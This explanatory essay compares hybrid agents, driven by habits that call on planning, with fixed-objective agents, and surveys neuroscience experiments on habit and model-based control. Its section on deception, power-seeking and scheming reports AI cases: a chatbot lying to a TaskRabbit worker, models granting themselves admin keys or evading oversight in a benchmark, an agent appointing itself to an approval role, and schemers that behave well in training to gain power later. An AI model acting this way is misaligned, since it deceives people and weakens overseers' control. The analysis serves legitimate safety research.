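# Agents whose learned habits and drives call on general-purpose planning

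## What a hybrid agent is and how it differs from a single-goal agent

A hybrid agent acts mostly on learned habits and drives, and uses a general ability to plan when the situation requires it. Its actions do not all serve a single objective. People are a familiar example. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because much of the writing on the risks of advanced AI assumes an agent that always serves one unchanging goal, and there is no reason to expect the two kinds of agent to be dangerous in the same way.

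A woman showers, makes coffee and starts her usual drive to work without deciding on any of it. Then she finds the road blocked. She pictures the streets around her, remembers that only two bridges cross the river and that the nearer one jams before nine, and chooses a route over the other. Ten minutes later she is back on her usual road and thinking about something else.

Most of what she did that morning came from contextual heuristics, which are learned tendencies to act or think in a certain way when a situation has certain features. For example, she brakes when she sees a red light. A drive is a heuristic that pushes toward an outcome, such as food, approval or a finished task. Her pull toward being at her desk by nine is a drive. Her picture of the streets is part of her world model, the internal representation of how her surroundings work and respond to her actions. A general-purpose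 planner took a goal (reach the office) and that model and returned a series of turns. Each use of the planner is a planning call, which has a given goal, covers a limited span of consequences, and then ends.

*What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that accepts a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well on it. The driver could use the same ability to organize a wedding, whereas a satnav only finds routes. The planner can start from the tightest constraint instead of inventing whole plans and scoring them one by one. In johnswentworth's example, a person planning a trip to the grocery store has a crowded calendar, so they first find a free slot and then look for a shop near wherever they will be. The driver did much the same when she began with the bridges.

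Psychologists and neuroscientists make a related distinction between model-free control, which chooses actions by their stored values, and model-based control, which uses a world model to work out consequences. Arbitration is their term for the process that decides which controller or drive determines behaviour at a given moment, and experiments on animal and human brains give some evidence about how it works. These terms do not exactly match the ones used for hybrid agents, because a heuristic can be a habit of thought, such as checking the map whenever traffic slows, that starts the planner instead of competing with it.

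### The fixed-objective agent

A fixed-objective agent has an outermost process that always serves one unchanging goal. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described this design as a set of assumptions that people working on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what humans intend) tended to make without arguing for them. Under these assumptions, the agent has a single terminal goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. The goal is a fixed part of the agent's structure, and no process within the agent will ever change it. The agent also has, or behaves exactly as if it had, an outermost loop that optimizes for the goal by choosing which of the agent's abilities to use and what to use them for.

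In a single-goal agent, control runs only from the goal to the routines that serve it. Suppose the agent's goal is to make paperclips and it happens to be playing chess. Winning is then an instrumental goal, something the agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The agent relies on a chess routine to choose its moves, since the paperclip goal doesn't specify how to play chess. But nothing that happens inside the chess routine can change the paperclip goal. nostalgebraist calls such agents "wrapper-minds" because the goal is wrapped around everything else.

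nostalgebraist offered humans as the counterexample. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, had pointed out that intelligent agents trace consequences across domains: a chess move helps win a game, the game helps win a tournament, and the prize money pays for a rental car to drive to the supermarket for milk. nostalgebraist agreed that people do this, but argued that they can do it without applying the same reasoning to their whole lives in service of one goal. People's goals also change, often with their approval. A child who loves spaceships may study astronautical engineering at eighteen and prefer theoretical physics at thirty. A fixed-objective agent would try to prevent such a change, because a later self with a different goal would serve its present goal badly.

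The example shows that great general ability can exist without the fixed-objective structure, but not that training an AI will produce something humanlike in this respect, or that a hybrid will stay a hybrid. Some alignment researchers expect hybrids to become single-goal agents or to build them. The difference mattered to nostalgebraist because it affects whether anyone could reason with a powerful AI about what it wants. An agent with revisable goals might be open to persuasion, while a wrapper-mind could understand the argument perfectly and still keep its goal.

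### Three designs when the situation changes

Agents range from those with a single fixed objective to those with only heuristics. In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) describes this range by whether an agent's mind divides into a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. In the clean case, changing the slot redirects the whole engine. In the messy case, the agent's apparent goals emerge from many heuristics and desires triggered by particular situations, and its values are not sharply separate from its capabilities. Carlsmith also borrows the word "sphex-ish", from a digger wasp with a rigid nesting routine, for behaviour that looks purposeful until conditions change slightly. He suspects that people fall somewhere in the middle, since they can take on almost any task on request but also reach for a cookie because they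 walked past the jar.

A hybrid agent has something like a goal slot, since every planning call needs a goal, but different drives and heuristics fill the slot at different times. It therefore behaves differently from a single-goal agent when circumstances change.

| What changes | Heuristics only | Hybrid | Fixed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual road closes | Stops, or does whatever a barrier happens to trigger | Plans a detour, then returns to habit | Plans a detour, if going to work still serves the objective |
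| It is a public holiday | Drives to work | May drive to work, since nothing on the way triggers planning | Stays at home, if it knows the date and work was only a means |
| Someone argues well that the job is not worth doing | Carries on | May come to want something else | May change its means, never its objective |
| A chance appears to gain money or access | Takes it only if a learned cue is present | Takes it if an active drive or a current plan makes it useful | Takes it whenever it helps the objective, in any setting |

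A holiday distinguishes a hybrid agent from a single-goal agent better than a closed road does, since both agents would find a way around the closed road. On a holiday, a hybrid agent can set off for work out of habit. Many people have done this even though they knew the date, because nothing that morning prompted them to use what they knew.

Relying on habits does not by itself make an agent a hybrid, however, because a single-goal agent with limited time to think would rely on them too. Carlsmith observes that a trader with good rules of thumb for the bond market will often beat one who reasons explicitly about every trade, even though the same rules would fail elsewhere. When a habit stops serving the supposed goal and the agent has the information to notice, a single-goal agent would drop the habit, while a hybrid may keep following it.

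Hybrid and single-goal agents also fail differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, distinguishes out-of-distribution failure, where a system stops doing its job on inputs or tasks absent from its training, from goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training data but generalises incorrectly to new data. An agent made only of heuristics should mostly fail in the first way. An agent with a planner can stay competent and pursue the wrong outcome, which is usually worse. In a hybrid, the outcome it pursues depends on which drive the new situation activates, so someone who has observed it in one setting may know little about how it will behave in the next.

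### Deception, power-seeking and scheming

Deception means causing false beliefs in others because this helps to reach a goal, whether or not the deceiver plans it. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, even if it does not literally aim to make anyone believe something false. This definition suits hybrid agents because it covers both habit and planning. A chatbot that learned in training that flattery earns approval may flatter out of habit, without planning. In another case that Park and colleagues discuss, OpenAI's chatbot, as a step toward finishing a task, told a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit that it was not a robot so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it.

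Power-seeking means acquiring resources, access or influence because they help with many goals, and it can be done entirely in the open. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar's (2026) test, *SysAdmin*, puts language models in charge of a Linux computer to see whether they acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what their tasks need. For example, a model asked to set up secure remote login exceeds its task if it also gives itself a permanent key to the administrator's account. Over 2,800 tasks, the researchers estimated power-seeking rates between zero and about 5% for each of seven models. The test blurs the concept somewhat because one of its five categories is strategic concealment, so the score can include some deception. The automated judges also flagged excess whether or not the model had stated a motive, so a careless habit of installing too much could count as power-seeking.

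Scheming is a more serious charge. It means deceiving overseers, in training or in use, to serve a hidden goal that lasts across situations, though usage varies a good deal. Carlsmith's full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), reserves the word for AIs that perform well in training specifically to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. *SchemeArena* (2026) instructs its human annotators to require both a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power and deliberate hiding. One example in the instructions is an agent that proposes a new "Security Officer" role with approval power over every change, then assigns itself the role.

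*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, however long it lasts. It identifies 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X. That category also includes misaligned behaviour without concealment and concealment without misalignment. The figure is a useful record of trouble in real deployments, but it does not show how many agents have lasting hidden goals.

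The driver example illustrates how the three terms differ. If she arrives late and blames an accident that never happened, she is deceiving her manager, and the deception ends once the manager accepts the excuse. If she copies the master key because it might be useful, she is seeking power, though she may do it openly. A colleague who has kept perfect accounts for six years so that the firm will one day give them control of the safe is scheming.

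Carlsmith notes that a pure schemer behaves well only because it has calculated that good behaviour serves its goals. The habits behind that behaviour therefore can't be wholly automatic, because some longer-running reasoning must be able to switch them off when good behaviour stops serving those goals. Conflicting drives make this harder. Carlsmith imagines Bob, an animal-rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities, and Fred, who simply enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because his compassion keeps interfering. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that scheming may require a cleaner sort of goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does. A hybrid agent could deceive or seek power within a single planning call, but to scheme it would need something that carries over from one call to the next.

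### Four questions about a planning call

Whether such an agent really has goals is disputed. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) named two positions. Goal realism is the view that a trained network contains a distinct goal that explains its behaviour, while goal reductionism is the view that "goal" only summarizes many behavioural tendencies. A hybrid agent can partly fit both views, because its planner receives a definite goal on each call but no one goal explains the agent as a whole.

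Watching behaviour will not always decide the issue. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, take the case of a mouse in a maze. If the maze has no cheese in it, a mouse that seeks cheese is indistinguishable from one that wanders at random. If there is cheese, the mouse might be after this piece, or any piece, or an end to hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This seems too strong, since an experimenter can move the cheese, or feed the mouse beforehand, and so rule out some of the candidates. But it is a good reason to ask about particular planning calls before asking about the agent's goals in general:

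1. What triggers planning?
2. Who or what supplies the goal?
3. How far ahead does the planner look?
4. What persists after the call?

A barrier triggered the driver's planning, her drive to be on time supplied the goal, and the plan covered perhaps the next half hour. Afterwards she remembered that the road was shut, and that memory might become a new habit if the roadworks last. In a fixed-objective agent, these features hardly vary between calls to the planner. The goal always comes from the outermost loop, planning extends as far ahead as the objective does, and the goal remains after every call.

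The answers matter for assessing risk. An overseer who knows what triggers planning knows which situations to watch. A goal stated in a user's request is easier to inspect than one supplied by an internal drive. When an agent plans only half an hour ahead, it has little reason to seek money or influence that would become useful next year.

Persistence is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because an agent can keep pursuing a goal without carrying it in memory from one step to the next. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that wrote code for short lists of tasks. They found a sparse set of attention heads (components that fetch information from earlier in the text) whose output encodes the next task before the model starts to write it. The encoding remains detectable while the model works, but the model seems to recompute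 it rather than carry it forward. It keeps re-reading the task description, comparing it with the code so far, and working out what remains to be done.

When the researchers made a broad set of these heads read a different task description partway through, the model switched to the corresponding task about 94% of the time. Transplanting the model's record of its own progress redirected it only about 57% of the time, against 3% for randomly chosen heads, so the account is still incomplete. In this model, the goal persisted mainly in the prompt, where anyone could read or change it. A hidden goal that lasted across situations would have to persist somewhere else, perhaps in notes the agent keeps, or in a drive that the same kind of situation triggers each time.

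## How brains choose between habit and planning

Psychologists can get rats to do something like the holiday drive to work. In a procedure called outcome devaluation, they remove the reason for a learned action and see whether the animal keeps performing it. These experiments, and later ones on people, give detailed evidence about what triggers planning in an animal that also has habits.

### Outcome devaluation

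A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets, which drop into a tray called the magazine. The experimenter then makes the pellets unwanted, without letting the rat press, by feeding it as many as it will eat or by pairing them with illness. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing produces nothing. If pellets still arrived, the rat could learn from experience that pressing was no longer worthwhile, and even a pure habit would fade. Without them, the rat can press less only by combining two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are no longer good.

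The procedure bears on an old dispute between Edward Tolman, who held that rats learn what their actions lead to, and Edward Thorndike, who held that reward strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response. As Drummond and Niv (2024) explain, if Tolman was right, a rat should press the lever less once it no longer wants the food, and also once pressing no longer affects whether food arrives. If Thorndike was right, the rat should at first keep pressing in both cases.

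Rats use both habit and planning, depending on their training. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) reviewed the experiments in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. After moderate training, rats press a lever much less for a devalued food than for one they still want. Devaluation makes little difference to rats trained extensively with one lever and one food. But rats that learn two actions for two foods, pressing a lever for one and pulling a chain for the other, stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Checking the food magazine, the last step before the food, also stays sensitive, but the evidence for this is thinner because in the experiment that Daw, Niv and Dayan cite, the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats.

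Researchers dispute the effect of overtraining. López, Soto and Bura (2016) point to a 2002 study by Colwill and Triola as evidence against it. Results in people are mixed. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues in which people with little training responded less for a devalued food, while people with extensive training did not. But in 2018 de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to induce habits. People obviously have habits outside the laboratory, so perhaps a few sessions of button-pressing are not enough to form one, or perhaps the unusual final test prompts people to think about what they are doing.

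An overtrained rat that keeps pressing the lever acts as a hybrid agent would. It turns down the pellets if offered them, so it has the information it needs to stop pressing, but it doesn't use it. The rat could still have a single objective, because the test is brief, and an animal that saved effort by relying on old estimates of what pressing was worth would behave the same way until it revised them.

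Brain damage separates the two kinds of control more sharply. The striatum is a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Dolan and Dayan report that rats with damage to its dorsolateral part remain sensitive to devaluation even after extended training, whereas rats with damage to its dorsomedial part become habitual early. Similarly, in the frontal cortex, damage to the prelimbic region makes rats insensitive to devaluation after both short and long training, while damage to the infralimbic region keeps them sensitive after both. Each kind of control can therefore operate without the other, and the two use at least partly separate circuits.

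The infralimbic result also shows that forming a habit doesn't erase the knowledge used for planning. When experimenters inactivate this region in rats that have already become habitual, the rats become sensitive to devaluation again, so they must still have known what the lever was for.

Experiments with salt suggest that a bodily need can supply the planner's goal. Dolan and Dayan describe two groups of thirsty rats, one pressing a lever for water and the other for a salt solution. When the experimenters later deprived both groups of salt, the rats that had worked for the solution pressed more than the others, even though the lever no longer delivered anything to either group. They had learned that the lever produced salt before they had any use for it, and they acted on that knowledge once they needed salt.

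Rats sometimes appear to plan. At a fork in a maze, a rat may hesitate and look back and forth between the paths, a behavior psychologists call vicarious trial and error. Rats that do this more tend to learn better, and they do it less as they come to know the maze. Cells in the hippocampus that usually fire when the rat is in a particular place also fire at these forks, in patterns that suggest the rat is mentally exploring the routes ahead.

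### Stored values and calculated values

The standard formulas for habit and planning come from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from reward. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) set them out side by side in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*. In both formulas, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, meaning the total expected reward from then on.

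A model-free controller stores these values and corrects them after each action. Suppose the action brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′. The controller works out a prediction error, δ, and adjusts the stored value by a fraction of it:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · δ

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action available in the new situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. If pressing a lever has a stored value of 0.5 and turns out to be worth 1, a learning rate of 0.2 raises the stored value to 0.6. The stored value reflects how rewarding pressing has been but doesn't record that the reward was pellets, so making the rat sick of pellets doesn't change it.

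A model-based controller instead learns which situations each action leads to, with what probability P and what immediate reward R. It calculates values when it needs them:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over every situation the action might lead to. For each situation, the controller adds the immediate reward to the value of the best way to continue, then weights the total by the situation's probability. The Q on the right is computed with the same formula one step later, so the calculation branches into a tree of possible futures. If the reward for eating a pellet falls from 1 to 0, the calculated value of pressing falls too, because every branch that made pressing worthwhile ends in a pellet.

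Many neuroscientists equate habits with model-free control, partly because the brain cells that release dopamine fire in a pattern resembling δ (O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, 2017). Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig disagree, proposing in *Habits without values* (2019) that a habit stores no value. In their account, an action becomes habitual in a situation because the animal has often performed it there, whether or not it was rewarded. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum in mice that fits this proposal. The signal reflected how far the mouse's action differed from the one it usually took in that situation, rather than how much reward followed.

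Habits might be stored values of actions, or they might be built from repetition alone. Either kind would keep an overtrained rat pressing a lever. To tell them apart, an experimenter could get an animal to repeat an action that earns it nothing. The repetition should strengthen the action only if habits are built from repetition alone. The answer affects how many of an agent's habits count as drives, since a habit formed by repetition alone does not push toward any outcome.

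### The two-step task

Devaluing a food gives an experimenter one test of what the animal does next. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that tests people on every trial. A participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and choosing B reverses these odds. Each screen offers two options, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants always have more to learn.

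The revealing trials are those in which a first choice leads to its less usual screen and the participant then wins. Suppose every option starts with a value of 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting. The participant chooses A, lands on the blue screen, picks an option there and wins, which counts as a reward of 1. The prediction error is 0.5, so the value of that blue option rises to 0.75. A model-free controller can also pass the error back to the first choice. If it passes back all of it, A rises to 0.75 while B stays at 0.5, and the controller chooses A again. (The participants seemed to pass back only part of the error, which makes the effect smaller but does not reverse it.)

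A model-based controller uses the same win differently. The best blue option is now worth 0.75 and the best pink option 0.5, so it calculates:

A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

After a win on the unusual screen, the model-free controller chooses A again, while the model-based controller switches to B because B is the better way to get back to the blue screen. After a loss there, the model-free controller switches to B and the model-based controller chooses A again. On trials that lead to the usual screen, both controllers make the same choice.

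Seventeen people completed 201 trials each, and their choices showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether they had reached the usual screen. When the researchers fitted a model that mixed the two sets of values, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. With those weights, A in the example is worth about 0.68 and B about 0.57, so a typical participant would lean toward repeating A. Individuals varied a good deal, with the reward effect clear in 14 of the 17 people and the sign of planning clear in 10.

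Model-based choice in this task seems to depend on the same mental resources as other demanding work. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants had to hold two numbers in mind during some trials. On those trials the signs of planning almost vanished. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar shift when magnetic stimulation disrupted a region on the right side of the frontal cortex. Disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity.

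However, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue that people who plan with an inaccurate model can make choices that look model-free, a point Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *When models matter*. For example, a participant who chooses A and then wins on the blue screen may conclude that A now usually leads to blue. If the participant chooses A again for that reason, the choice is planned, but the analysis would count it as model-free. The 61% figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how far these participants relied on stored values than as a measurement of habit.

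A habit could also be a whole sequence of actions that the planner selects as a unit. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* tested this with a version of the two-step task. People reused two-step sequences and seemed to choose among them mainly by planning, since the effect of a win on repeating a sequence was larger when the win had followed the usual transition. In that case, habit and planning would not compete, because planning would choose the sequence and habit would carry out its steps.

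### What decides when to plan

Daw, Niv and Dayan propose that the brain uses whichever controller, habit or planning, is less uncertain about an action's value. In their model, each controller keeps a probability distribution over that value, and the one with the smaller variance decides. The planner's uncertainty comes partly from errors in its own calculations, which accumulate with every step it looks ahead. The habit controller's stored values need no such calculation but make poor use of experience, because a reward updates the values of earlier actions one step at a time, and the world may have changed before the update reaches them.

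This explains the results from rats rather well. Early in training the rat has little experience, and the planner makes better use of it. Later the stored values become accurate enough to control the lever press, which is two steps from the food. The planner keeps control of checking the magazine, because that action takes one step fewer to evaluate. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, so the planner keeps its early advantage. Daw, Niv and Dayan reproduced all of these patterns in simulation. They also predicted that unexpected changes in a task would bring planning back, and that a demanding second task would suppress it.

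For some actions, a rat responds to devaluation only if it has already tasted the food in its new, unwanted state, an effect psychologists call incentive learning. The usual explanation is that the planner needs the taste to learn the food's new value. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggest that the taste instead makes the planner's estimates more certain, which allows planning to override the habit. If they are right, rats with a damaged habit system should respond to devaluation without tasting the food first, because they would have no habit to override.

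In this model both controllers work toward the same reward, and a habit only estimates, with less computation, what a planner would work out. An animal built this way would have habits and a planner but no competing objectives. Nearly all experiments on arbitration offer one kind of reward at a time, so they do not test the assumption of a shared reward, and they leave open what happens when several drives compete.

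Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) propose that control depends on each controller's reliability, meaning how accurate its recent predictions have been. As Kool and colleagues describe the model, an arbitrator uses these reliabilities to set a single weight for the whole system, with a built-in preference for the model-free controller because it takes less effort. Daw, Niv and Dayan's model instead compares uncertainty separately for each action. The two models' predictions could differ for someone who keeps misjudging where one choice leads. Under the reliability model, that person should come to plan less across the whole task, not just for that choice.

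Brain imaging gives the reliability account some support. Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator* identifies two areas toward the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, that seem to weigh the two controllers' predictions. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* replicated the finding for the inferior lateral area, where activity most closely followed the reliability of whichever controller was doing better at the time. An arbitrator would need this information, but imaging of this kind only records correlations, so it doesn't prove that the area arbitrates.

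Neither account explains why people plan more when there is more to win, because multiplying every reward by five doesn't make any prediction more certain or reliable. Kool and colleagues therefore treat planning as worthwhile only when it earns enough extra reward to justify the time and effort it takes.

To test this, the researchers first had to fix a flaw in the two-step task. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* showed that planning earns no more reward in the original version, mainly because the first choice matters too little and the payoffs are too hard to learn. Among 197 people who played it, the correlation between planning and reward was only 0.10. The new version has two starting screens, each with its own pair of spaceships, one that always flies to a red planet and one that always flies to a purple planet. A planner who finds treasure on the red planet knows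 which ship to take from either screen, while a model-free learner has to discover it separately for each. Among 184 people who played this version, the correlation was 0.55.

The researchers then multiplied the rewards by five on random trials and told participants in advance. People planned more on these trials in the new task, but not in the original one, where planning didn't help. The result is persuasive because the rewards rose equally in both tasks, so larger rewards alone can't explain the extra planning.

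It leaves open how the brain knows that planning will help. If it calculated exactly what a plan would gain, it would have to plan in order to decide whether to plan. Kool and colleagues raise this objection against two earlier cost-benefit models, by Keramati and colleagues in 2011 and Pezzulo and colleagues in 2013, which require the agent to estimate the value of the information that planning would provide. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015), in *Deciding How To Decide*, suggest a rough shortcut:

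net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

Controllability here is how much better the best available action is than a typical one. Average reward stands for what the person could have earned elsewhere in the same time. People should therefore plan less when their choices hardly affect the outcome or when they could earn more elsewhere.

Kool and colleagues suggest instead that the brain learns from experience how well each controller has worked in a given kind of situation, subtracts a penalty for planning, and uses the controller that comes out ahead. This learning is itself model-free. On this account the decision to plan is a sort of habit, as in a hybrid agent whose contextual heuristics call the planner. A person might start planning because planning has worked in similar situations, without calculating what it will achieve this time.

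### Whether people learn when to plan

Held and colleagues tested whether people can pick up such a habit without instruction. They had 140 first-year psychology students play a version of the spaceship task. For the first 125 trials, one group saw the starting screen change on 80% of trials, so it helped to carry what they had learned from one pair of ships to the other. The other group saw the same screen again on 80% of trials, so they could do well by repeating whatever had just worked. Nobody told them about the difference. Both groups then played another 125 trials in which the screen changed half the time.

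In this second phase, the group used to changing screens had an average model-based weight of 0.79, against 0.67 for the other group. The difference was modest but statistically significant, and it persisted after the conditions that produced it had ended. But when the researchers analysed more directly how often participants returned to a planet after a good or bad result, they found no reliable difference between the groups. The finding therefore depends on how well the fitted model describes people's choices. Held and colleagues' simulations also suggest that the benefit of planning was small even with frequent changes (a correlation of 0.17 between planning and reward), so the students had only a weak signal to learn from.

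The task may misclassify planners, but this would weaken these results less than it weakens the original two-step results. Held and colleagues point out that the less model-based group may have been using a low-effort, inaccurate model rather than no model at all. In that case, people would still have learned how much effort to put into choosing.

### How far ahead people plan

All these accounts treat an action's value as coming from one controller, or from a blend of the two. Keramati and colleagues propose that the planner itself uses stored values. It looks k steps ahead, adds up the rewards it foresees, and then relies on habit for everything after that:

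Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ · Q_habit(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the last situation the planner foresees, and Q_habit is the stored value of continuing from there. Chess programs similarly search several moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is. When k is zero, the agent acts purely from habit, and when k is large enough, it relies entirely on planning. The account predicts that time pressure should make people plan less deeply, but not necessarily stop planning.

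The original two-step task is too short to show this, so Keramati and colleagues added a third stage. Two choices, each with a usual (70%) and an unusual (30%) result, led to one of four final screens. Only one of these held a reward, which stayed there for about five trials before moving. After a win, someone who plans all the way tries to get back to the same final screen. Someone who plans one step tries only to get back to the middle screen, because its stored value has just gone up. This is what each strategy does with the first choice after a win:

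| Transitions on the winning trial | Plans all the way | Plans one step, then uses habit | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, then usual | Repeats | Repeats | Repeats |
| Usual, then unusual | Switches | Repeats | Repeats |
| Unusual, then usual | Switches | Switches | Repeats |
| Unusual, then unusual | Repeats | Switches | Repeats |

In the bottom row, a full planner repeats the original first choice because two consecutive unusual transitions led to the final screen that this choice normally leads to.

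Fifteen people had two seconds for each of two successive choices, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. For the first choice, the best-fitting model in both groups combined full planning with one-step planning and had no pure-habit component. The hurried group relied more on one-step planning. The raw choices showed this difference after wins but not after losses. The groups were small, but people under time pressure seem to have shortened their plans more than they abandoned them. At the second choice, with only one step left to plan, the estimated weight on pure habit was 0.59 in the hurried group and 0.37 in the other.

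If planning works like this, an agent can plan competently and still pursue an outdated goal. For example, a driver might set off for the office on a public holiday, meet a closed road and work out a clever way around it. She plans only as far as the office and relies on a stored value for being there, which doesn't reflect whether anyone else will be. To predict what she'll do, it would help to know how far ahead she plans and which stored values she uses where her planning stops.

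Planning may also change the stored values. Daw, Gershman and colleagues scanned participants during the two-step experiment and looked at the ventral striatum, an area that neuroscientists had associated with purely model-free prediction errors. Its activity reflected both model-free and model-based values, and the model-based component was larger in people whose choices showed more planning. One explanation they offer is that planning helps to train the habit system, which could then repeat the planned choices without further planning.

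Engineers have built systems that learn this way. Kool and colleagues describe Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, in which a world model generates simulated experience and a model-free learner trains on it. The brain may do something similar during rest and sleep, when cells in the rat's hippocampus replay sequences of places. If so, an agent could keep acting on the conclusions of a plan after losing the goal that the plan served.

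## Habits that pick the goal for planning

Participants in a two-step experiment hardly have to decide what to aim for, because the task has only six states that a planner could try to reach, by Kool and colleagues' count. A person with a free morning could aim at almost anything, and nobody can find a good goal among so many by considering each one in turn.

Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, propose that people choose goals by habit and then plan how to reach them. They give the example of a journalist who covers a different story every day. "Obtain interviews" was a valuable goal yesterday and probably still is, so she can adopt it without working out again what interviews are for. But getting an interview with the president takes different steps from getting one with a dissident, so she has to plan because no fixed routine would get her both.

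On this account, a person stores a value for pursuing a goal g in a situation s, much as a model-free controller stores a value for an action. In its simplest form, the update after a reward r would be:

Q(s, g) ← Q(s, g) + α · [r − Q(s, g)]

This rule credits the goal with any reward that follows, even an accidental one. Cushman and Morris used accidental rewards to test their proposal.

### A reward that should change nothing

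In one version of the task, a participant chooses on each trial between two of four possible actions. Actions 1 and 3 usually lead to a blue screen, and actions 2 and 4 usually lead to a red one. All four have the same small chance of leading to a green screen instead.

Suppose a participant chooses action 1, presumably aiming for blue, but lands on green and wins money. Her next choice is between actions 3 and 4. A planner has learned that green pays, but both actions are equally likely to lead there, so the win gives it no reason to prefer either. Ordinary habit learning would strengthen action 1, which is no longer available. But if the participant stores a value for aiming at blue, the win raises that value, and she will lean toward action 3.

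She can do this only because she knows that action 3 leads to blue. The stored value determines her goal, and she uses her model of the task to find an action that achieves it. The usual trials can't distinguish this from pure planning, because if action 1 had led to blue and blue had brought a reward, a pure planner would favour action 3 too.

After these accidental wins, participants favoured the other action with the same goal, and Kool and colleagues say this effect appeared in several experiments. It is the closest evidence from people for a hybrid agent whose habits set the planner's goals, but other explanations are possible. A participant who wrongly believed that actions 1 and 3 were the better route to green would choose action 3 by planning. A participant who thought of actions 1 and 3 as a single action with two labels might also show the effect, without storing any value for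 blue.

The participants had the information they needed to see that the win was irrelevant to blue, but the win still influenced them. In that respect they resemble the overtrained rat that keeps pressing for pellets it would refuse to eat. The result also doesn't show that people lack a single objective, since everyone in the task was working for money and an agent with a fixed objective might use the same shortcut.

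If choosing a goal can become a habit, the habit should outlast the rewards that created it. In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) tested this with 86 people. On each trial, participants saw a field of moving coloured shapes, and a cue showed whether to judge its colour, shape or direction. Correct answers on one of these three tasks earned money 85% of the time, against 15% for the other two. Participants then took a six-minute break and did another 192 trials, knowing they could no longer earn anything.

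Participants remained slightly better at the previously rewarded rule. Their responses were about 1.7% faster, and their odds of being right were 1.15 times as high, which would take someone from 75% correct to between 77% and 78%. Ballard and colleagues also expected the previously rewarded rule to make it harder to switch to the others, as a habit should, but they found no reliable sign of this. Because a cue specified the rule on every trial, the experiment shows that past reward helps people carry out a goal they have been given. It provides less evidence about which goal they would have chosen for themselves.

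### Which options come to mind

Past reward also affects which options people consider. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that stored values bring a few candidates to mind and that the person then evaluates only those candidates, based on the current situation.

They first simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up a stored value takes no time, evaluating an action for the present situation takes 1 unit, and carrying an action out takes 25. An agent that evaluates K actions before each choice can therefore act about this many times:

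1025 / (K + 25)

An agent that evaluates all 1,000 actions has time for only one choice, though an excellent one, while an agent that relies on stored values alone can act 41 times but chooses less well. Unless stored values matched the present situation perfectly, the agent earned most by evaluating between 2 and 12 actions. This advantage depends partly on how long actions take, since pure habit did better when actions were quick and stored values were fairly accurate.

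The experiments applied the logic of outcome devaluation to thinking. In the first, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose something to cook for dinner. Afterwards they listed every dish that had come to mind, including those they had rejected at once. They then rated how much they liked each dish in general and how well it suited that evening.

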